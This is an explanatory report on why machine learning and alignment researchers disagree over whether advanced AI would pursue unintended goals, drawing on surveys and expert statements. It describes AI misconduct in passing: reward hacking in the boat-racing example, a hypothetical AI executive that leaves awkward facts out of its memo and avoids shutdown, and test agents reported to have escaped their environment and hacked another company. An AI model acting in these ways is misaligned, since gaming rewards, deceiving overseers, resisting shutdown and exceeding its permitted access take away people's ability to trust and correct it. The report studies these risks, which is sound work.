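# Why machine learning and alignment researchers disagree about whether advanced AI would pursue the wrong goals

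## The argument in dispute and the people who dispute it

Alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend. Many alignment researchers think that highly capable systems may come to pursue goals nobody meant them to have, and that the result could be an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Many researchers in machine learning, the wider discipline that produces these systems, think this is unlikely, far off or repairable. The two groups share a technical background and mostly agree about how developers build the systems, but they disagree about what to expect from them.

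### How developers make a modern model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The adjustable strengths of these connections are called weights, and an algorithm sets them rather than a person. When the model makes mistakes in training, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. What counts as a mistake depends on the stage of training.

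The first stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It gives every candidate a probability, and its score, the *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6. The algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, which takes a good deal of knowledge about the world. It is still a poor assistant. It may continue a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

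Developers then train the model using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict those judgements, and the algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make answers that the second network scores highly more likely.

Developers then train the model on tasks that a computer can grade automatically. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, and an attempt earns a reward if the answer is right or the program passes its tests. Training makes whatever led to the rewarded attempts more likely next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from these later stages of training, and from extra computing power when models are used, rather than from larger models alone. Developers also use training on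 rewarded tasks to produce *agents*, systems that choose sequences of actions to achieve an outcome.

### The objective and the goal

An *objective* is the quantity that training or planning maximises or minimises: the loss in pretraining and the reward later on. A *goal* is an outcome that the trained system steers towards across varied situations. A system's goal is not necessarily what its makers rewarded, though it is easy to assume so. The objective is part of the training process and determines which changes training makes to the weights, but nobody writes it into the finished model as an instruction.

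School exams work in a similar way. A school rewards marks. One pupil studies because she likes chemistry and another because he wants the marks, and both come top, so the school can't tell them apart by their results. Now suppose that someone leaves the answer sheet on an unattended desk. The two pupils will probably behave differently, although the school gave them the same objective for years. (The comparison is imperfect. Pupils arrive at school with likes and dislikes, whereas a network starts from random weights, and it is a matter of dispute how far a trained network has goals in this sense at all.)

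### The argument in five steps

The case for concern, in the form that most alignment researchers would recognise, goes like this:

1. AI systems become highly capable, able to do many important tasks at or above human level, and they act as agents.
2. The objective is wrong. It leaves out or misstates something that its designers care about, which is *misspecification*, and the system learns to do well on it in a way they did not want, which is *reward hacking*.
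3. Or the objective is fine and training instils a different goal anyway, one that fits the training situations but diverges from the intended goal elsewhere. This is *goal misgeneralisation*.
4. A system with a wrong goal has reason to gain power and to avoid shutdown. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, and a system that people have switched off achieves nothing. The claim that many different final goals give reason for the same subgoals goes by the name of *instrumental convergence*.
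5. People fail to notice the fault, or fail to correct it, before the system is beyond their control.

The usual example of the second step is a boat-racing game. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, recounts how OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent got its highest score by going in circles, crashing repeatedly and setting itself on fire, instead of racing to the finish. The pupil who wanted marks illustrates the third step, since there was nothing wrong with the exam.

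The conclusion requires step 1, either step 2 or step 3, step 4, and step 5. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of these four requirements, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. This leaves a lot of room for disagreement, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Someone who gives each requirement an 80% chance would give the conclusion about 41%, while someone who gives each 50% would give it about 6%. Someone could agree with the alignment researchers about nearly everything, giving the first three requirements 80% each, and still end up at about 0.5% because they see only a 1% chance that people would fail to correct the fault.

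This is why it helps little to know only that somebody rejects the conclusion. One critic may reject step 1, expecting no such agents for decades. Another may expect them soon but reject step 4, because nothing in a chatbot's training seems to require a desire to survive. A third may accept those steps but trust engineers to fix what goes wrong. These critics would find one another's reasons unconvincing, and evidence that changed one critic's mind might not change the others'.

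Published versions of the argument divide it differently. Hadshar uses four parts, beginning with the preconditions of capability and ending with the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises. He adds the incentive to build such systems and frames the difficulty of alignment as a comparison: an aligned system must be much harder to build than a misaligned one that still looks attractive to deploy. He assigned rough probabilities to the premises and arrived at about 5% for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. The most pessimistic version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem since long before language models. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, hold that AI will not stop at human level, that superintelligent AI is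 very likely to be goal-oriented and to pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome of building it with anything like present methods is human extinction. Carlsmith's steps are close to theirs, and most of the difference in their conclusions comes from how likely they think each step is. Even people who accept the form of the argument can therefore disagree widely about the risk.

### Two groups with a blurred border

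In this report, a *mainstream machine learning researcher* is someone who publishes in general machine learning venues and does not work mainly on alignment. An *alignment researcher* works mainly on making AI systems do what people intend, with advanced systems in mind. These terms describe what people work on, which is only a rough guide to what they believe.

The most famous exceptions are leading figures in mainstream machine learning. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were among the more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers who signed it, but LeCun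 had not, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, had made the case for concern in a 2019 book. Bengio repeated his warning in May 2026, and *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his fear of machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

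Some alignment researchers are optimists, which also blurs the line between the two fields. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who have both worked on alignment, argued in 2023 that AI would be easy to control. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, was for years among the more hopeful. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, writes that he long believed progress would be gradual and that people could make it safe, but has now changed his view. His career also shows how much the two fields have mixed. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits him with inventing RLHF while he led alignment at OpenAI, and RLHF is now an ordinary part of making a commercial chatbot.

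The people in this dispute also differ in how well they know the argument. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. The public debate also includes politicians, investors and critics of the industry, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of voices rather than two sides. Treating machine learning researchers and alignment researchers as two groups is therefore a simplification, but it keeps attention on people who know how the systems work and still disagree.

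### The warnings of September 2026

Concerned researchers became much blunter in public in the autumn of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

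Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the extinction risk, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Later that month, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a figure of at least 10% in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research and called it "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

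Christiano (2026) gave the fullest reasons, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He starts from the prospect that AI will soon do AI research by itself, and that each improvement will then supply more and better automated researchers to find the next one. He thinks this loop might produce superintelligent systems within months of full automation. Meanwhile, developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control, seek resources and cover their tracks. This is the argument above with very little time left for step 5. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warned that the numbers were subjective beliefs and did not come from a model. By mid-November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, as Constantin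 (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they refer to different outcomes and time spans. Hubinger, Hinton and Nanda were talking about extinction, while Christiano was talking about loss of control, after which, he wrote, most people *could* die. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, and Christiano's covers one or three years.

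The warnings are good evidence of what some well-placed researchers believe. Critics say that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours incumbents. Axios reported this charge but found it hard to reconcile with months of conversations inside the companies. It also fits Coxon badly, since he said he had left two months before his shares would have vested. Even sincere warnings may not be representative, however, because the people who spoke up chose to do so and nobody surveyed their colleagues. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that a substantial group at the leading companies shares Coxon's views, but suspects that life inside those companies distorts their judgement. The Next Web remarked that the week stood out for the scale of the reaction and the seniority of those who joined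 in, rather than for the argument itself.

LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of his own company, AMI Labs, remains the best-known dissenter. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported in October that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and that he blamed the summer's incidents on poor oversight and badly designed test environments. Lambert's reading of the Hugging Face affair is similar in one respect. He sees agents attempting the task people had given them, by means nobody knew they had. Christiano counts the recent incidents as public evidence that the danger from reward-seeking is more than theoretical. The two sides agree that the events took place but remain divided because they disagree about which step of the argument the events bear on.

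### Other worries about AI

Many people who dismiss the five-step argument are still worried about AI. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI is already doing harm and that many of the risks are real. He thinks talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he wants a debate about disasters caused by AI, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

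The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates loss of control from malicious use and from effects on jobs. Malicious use covers people who employ AI for crime, manipulation or weapons, where the system may do exactly what its user wants and the problem is the user. The report classes effects on jobs as systemic risks, and these could be severe even if every system were perfectly obedient. It classes loss of control as a malfunction in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

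Bias is an awkward case because it can have the same origin as the second step. Hadshar cites a healthcare screening system trained to predict the cost of care. Less money is spent on Black patients, who have unequal access to treatment, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illness. Cost was a poor proxy for need, so this was a clear and harmful case of misspecification. But the system only produced scores. It had no plans, nothing to gain from more computing power and no way to resist being replaced. A mainstream researcher can work on faults of this kind and still doubt that any of them leads to the fourth step.

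## What surveys and interviews show about each group's views

The researchers behind the warnings of September 2026 and the critics who answered them had all chosen to speak publicly. Surveys and interviews also reach people who have never made a public statement about the subject. Several teams have asked machine learning researchers about catastrophe, and a few have asked people who work on AI safety similar questions. The wording and dates varied, so comparing the answers takes some care.

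### How likely each group thinks a catastrophe is

Katja Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues polled machine learning researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* two years later. Grace leads the survey at AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. Her team looked for contact details for everyone who had recently published in one of six leading venues, such as the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and wrote to all those they found, about 20,000 people. Of these, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%, according to Grace in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the survey as being about the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

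Nearly all respondents answered a question about *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question assumed that such machines will exist one day. Respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Each respondent also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

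| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run result, supposing high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

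The question about inability to control AI is the closest to the five-step argument. Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet respondents gave it the higher median, as they had in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, so the groups should have been similar. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. The estimates are rough, so the difference between 5% and 10% should be given little weight.

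Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The median probability given to that outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, while the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 she described the results as "coming soon".

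The nearest equivalent for people who work on AI safety is a much smaller poll. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median probability for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%. The full range ran from 5%, which was the median among the machine learning authors, to 95%.

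On these figures, the typical safety leader puts the risk about five times as high as the typical machine learning author. Some of that gap may come from the dates, since AI improved a great deal in the 28 months between the two surveys. A lot of it must come from selection, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of reducing it. One critic within the field objected that the summit drew on a single cluster of like-minded people who represent perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. The leaders also meant different things by their answers. One put the risk of extinction itself below 10% and thought that permanent disempowerment might not even be bad. Many of the leaders work on policy or other risks rather than alignment research.

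Estimates tend to be lower when the outcome is only extinction. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 forecasting study in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%.

Experts' estimates are higher when less severe outcomes count as catastrophes, which explains some alarming numbers from 2026. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. In late 2025 they took 272 experts through three rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic result within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The study's definition of catastrophe included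 a million deaths or financial losses of more than $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Someone could therefore expect several such catastrophes and still consider human extinction absurd.

The experts rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information as the most severe risks. Systems that pursue unintended goals, which the study listed as a separate risk, did not make the top five. They may still account for part of the rating for dangerous capabilities, because the study's definition of that risk covers mass harm from misaligned systems as well as from malicious people. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, but that figure does not separate the two causes.

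### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London thought that asking for probabilities was the wrong approach. *What are AI researchers worried about?* analyses 4,260 survey responses from June and July 2024. The team had invited 99,516 people, picked at random from people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server, and offered no payment. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended.

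Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common topic at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Together, the people who mentioned existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment or unspecified safety fears made up at most 12%, since some answers fell into more than one category. The team titled one account of the results *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not".

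The 3% from UCL is the share of people whose greatest worry is existential risk, while the 5% from Grace is the median probability that respondents gave to a catastrophe. Researchers can take existential risk seriously without it being their greatest worry. For example, if every researcher thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of filling elections with fake videos, and they all named the fake videos as their greatest worry, UCL would find 0% and Grace would still find 5%.

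This pattern also appears within Grace's survey. Her team asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two scenarios involving AI systems with the wrong goals ranked seventh and tenth. More than half of those who answered another question thought people's worries about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. The same sample gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or a similar outcome.

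The UCL result is better evidence about researchers' priorities than about how likely they think the risk is. Hardly any of them raised it when left to choose a subject, so it is unlikely to shape what most of them work on. But the result gives no reason to think that they put the risk near zero. Answers also varied with expectations about capability. Half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is inevitable. They were much more likely than the doubters to name existential risk or alignment, while the doubters were more likely to name hype.

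Opinion may have shifted since Grace's 2023 survey, in which 35% of respondents preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in early November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two results don't measure how far opinion has moved, because Grace's respondents were choosing the speed that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, which is not the same as backing a halt at the frontier. A researcher might also want to slow down because of jobs or cyberattacks, without believing that AI systems will have goals of their own.

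### Which steps of the argument each group doubts

The probability a person gives for the conclusion doesn't show which step of the argument they doubt. Some of the better evidence about which steps researchers doubt comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML and found the other five through recommendations.

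Gates gave interviewees the example of an AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people, keep enough money in the bank and avoid side effects. Nobody knows how to turn wishes like these into mathematics that a system can optimise. Gates then asked what they thought of the argument, roughly step 2, that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Later in the example, the AI executive notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down. It also needs human approval, which is based on a one-page memo, so it leaves the awkward facts out of the memo. The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid shutdown and other limits on their goals, which is instrumental convergence, or step 4.

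The researchers were split on both arguments. Of the 95 who responded to the first, 55 said at some point that it was valid, as did 55 of the 91 who responded to the second. But 58 people also said at some point that the first argument was invalid, so at least 18 said both in one conversation, and at least 15 did the same with the second argument. Many of these people were still working out what they thought as they talked and had no settled position that a survey could have recorded.

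Some of them objected to the first argument because they expected ordinary AI development to solve the problem, or testing to catch faults before release. Others thought that designers would choose a better objective, or that a system could be safe enough without perfect alignment. Another objection was that people are also misaligned with one another, and society copes. The most common replies to the second argument were that nobody would design the loss function that way and that people or other AI systems would monitor the system.

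The researchers were mostly doubting steps 2 and 5, and hardly any of their replies challenge instrumental convergence itself. They said engineers would not give an AI executive a badly chosen goal or would stop it in time, but an AI executive with such a goal would still have reason to keep itself running. The reply about loss functions may also rest on a misunderstanding, because the argument does not need anyone to write self-preservation into the loss, as Gates had tried to make clear in the example.

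Acceptance of the first argument varied by subfield. Gates's team grouped researchers by the interests listed on their websites and Google Scholar profiles. In computer vision, 57% never called the argument valid, as did 58% in natural language processing, 30% in reinforcement learning, and 18% of those working on near-term safety and related subjects, such as fairness and robustness. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning researchers regularly see what agents do to earn rewards, whereas an image classifier takes no actions. But the groups were small, with 11 to 19 people in each, and the subfield labels were unreliable. Among deep learning researchers, the share was 35% when the team used the profiles and 55% when it used what people said in the interview. The team did not tag the transcripts blind, and nobody checked the tags thoroughly.

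Grace and colleagues found a similar attitude towards step 2 in their larger sample. They summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced system will do precisely what people tell it to, which may not be what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Researchers who think the problem is important and hard but not urgent presumably expect dangerous systems to be far away or expect to have time for repairs.

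Respondents were more doubtful about power-seeking. Grace's team listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each one. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked both groups to rate the same nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses (about 10%). The table gives each group's average rating, with the widest gaps between safety researchers and academics at the top.

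| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, whose own welfare matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
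| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

One might expect the groups to be furthest apart on whether machines will develop a drive to preserve themselves, since that is the part that sounds like science fiction. In fact all three groups lean slightly towards agreeing. The big gaps concern whether people could switch a misbehaving system off, and whether AGI is near enough to matter or within reach of present methods. These are steps 5 and 1. (This does not contradict the doubts about power-seeking among Grace's respondents. A system could resist being switched off without trying to take over anything.)

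The averages for safety researchers come from very few people. Field reports that this group made up about 9% of the sample, which would be ten respondents. Only seven seem to have rated these statements, judging by the group's nine averages, which all match a whole number divided by seven (1.29 is 9/7 and 3.71 is 26/7). Most of these safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship programme, which funded the survey. The gap on switching AI off is still hard to dismiss, because an average of 9/7 requires at least five of the seven to have chosen the lowest rating. The near-agreement on self-preservation is less certain, because the gap would have almost doubled if two of the seven had each answered one point higher.

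Across the whole sample, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes two clusters of belief. Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that others overstate the risks. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". Respondents with the opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tended to expect AIs to have self-preservation drives and to believe that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Many people hold a mixture of the two views. Academics' average response on whether people could always turn AI off was 2.93, where 3 is neutral, and 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

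Respondents who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were less likely to hold the tool view. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field also writes that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his own figures that is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and probably more, since the 63% includes people who had only heard of it.

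Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that others overstate the risks, but this could also be because worried people went and read about the subject. The correlation was also weak, at −0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. In Gates's interviews, only 41% of researchers had heard of AI alignment, but those who had were only slightly more likely to accept the first argument. Thirty people who hadn't heard of AI alignment also accepted it.

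Field also randomly assigned each survey respondent one of four short readings: an excerpt by Russell, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article on AI misuse that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had much the same effect. If ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's text should have raised concern more than the magazine article did. But a few minutes' reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people continued the survey after it. By contrast, in a follow-up five or six months after researchers talked with Gates, 51% of those who replied said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These results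 were self-reported, and there was no comparison group.

### The dispute over method

Grace's surveys have drawn the harshest criticism, mostly because their results made headlines. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

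Dietterich is right about the assumption, but it cannot explain the result, because the general question about extinction did not include that assumption and the median was again 5%. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because the median combines answers from respondents who may have been picturing different causes, such as a rogue system, an engineered virus or a war. AI Impacts similarly concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction and how much is severe disempowerment or some other disaster, and that respondents' written comments suggest the share for extinction may be low.

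O'Donovan and colleagues go further, arguing that the survey presents researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and so shows little about how uncertain and divided they are. The warning about privileged knowledge is fair, and Grace's team also says that the respondents are experts in AI research who may lack skill in forecasting. The criticism about uncertainty and division is less fair, because the published results include the spread of opinion, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

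The people who answered may also differ from those who did not. AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that gives existential risk a high priority, and worried researchers might be keener to reply. In AI Impacts' reply, Grace says that bias large enough to produce the headline result is implausible. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines. They had no special reason to take part, and their median was also 5%.

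However, the median could move without massive bias. In the question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad result. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be only half, and slightly more bias would bring the median below 5%. The finding that many researchers see a serious risk would survive much more bias. The share giving at least a 10% chance was 38%, and the true share would be as low as 10% only if those people were more than five times as likely to reply as the others. Nothing in the evidence suggests a difference that large.

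The UCL survey is more exposed to this problem. Its reported response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started it. About 5.3% of those invited finished the survey, and the 4,260 responses analyzed represent 4.3% of those invited. By comparison, 14% of the people Grace's team contacted reached the last question. The UCL team acknowledge that people who care to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

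Grace's defence against the charge of bias raises another problem, because if people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, that answer may be a quick guess. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and they did not have to justify their predictions in the survey. Grace can point out that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. But the guesses depend on wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. When asked about machines able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

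The format of the answer may matter even more. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the forecasting study with the superforecasters. They showed one group examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction as "1 in X" instead of a percentage. That group's answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A full six orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

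Grace doubts that this undermines her results. She argues that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many of her respondents gave 10% or more, and those answers are unlikely to be attempts at a tiny number. She also notes that the effect has appeared only once. These are good replies to the idea that people were rounding up, but weaker replies to the possibility that people have no definite probability in mind and are influenced by how the question is asked. In that case, a percentage scale would raise their answers and the example of lightning would lower them. Karger's team changed the examples and the format together, so it is hard to tell which caused the effect. The absolute numbers are therefore doubtful. The comparison between safety leaders at 25% and machine learning authors at 5% is more reliable, because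 both groups answered in percentages.

Readers can also mistake a predicted share of experts for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, and asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ, because an expert who is 90% sure that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Critics pointed out the error in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* in November 2025, and the institute corrected the wording.

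## Whether AI will be capable and agent-like enough for its goals to matter

The first step of the argument is that AI systems will become highly capable and will act as agents. Someone can accept the claim about capability and reject the one about agency, but for years many sceptics had no need to consider agency because they thought highly capable AI was decades away.

### The objection that such systems are too far off

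An earlier round of the survey by Grace's team, in 2016, drew responses from 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The survey asked some of them what people who worry about AI misunderstand, and 74 wrote an answer. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) sorts these answers into categories, with some answers in more than one. Thirteen people said that the worriers underestimate how far away general AI is at the present rate of progress, ten that they overestimate what existing systems can do, and nine that they underestimate the distance to open-ended tasks. Only five complained that people expect AI to go outside its programming.

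Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, suspected that the three largest of these complaints were really one view. As she paraphrased it, the impressive examples are a large fraction of everything AI can do, the problems must be very well specified, and nobody knows how to build a system that could manage life as a rat. She deferred to the researchers and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. The objection combined this forecast with an assumption she noticed AI researchers often make, that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen.

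In the same survey, half the respondents forecast the year by which a task would have an even chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates, including 2026.

| Task | Median year for an even chance | Median probability by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop worker | About 2022 | 55% |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2023 | 25% |
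| Write simple, readable Python programs from a specification and examples | 2026 | 50% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 5% |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | 2066 | 5% |
| Do the job of an AI researcher | 2066 | 0% |

(Different people filled the two columns, which is how the essay can have an even chance by 2023 in one and only a 25% chance by 2026 in the other.)

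In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The milestone that the survey forecast for 2066 also required a system to choose its own theorems and work without help, but this is a small reservation given that the proof came 40 years before that date.

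Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading labs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the company's code output per engineer at eight times its 2021–2025 average. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, remembers academics being averse to this kind of speculation in 2017. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he writes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say will stay out of reach for long. The researchers of 2016 were too optimistic about laundry but much too cautious about intellectual work, and Grace would have done better not to defer to them there.

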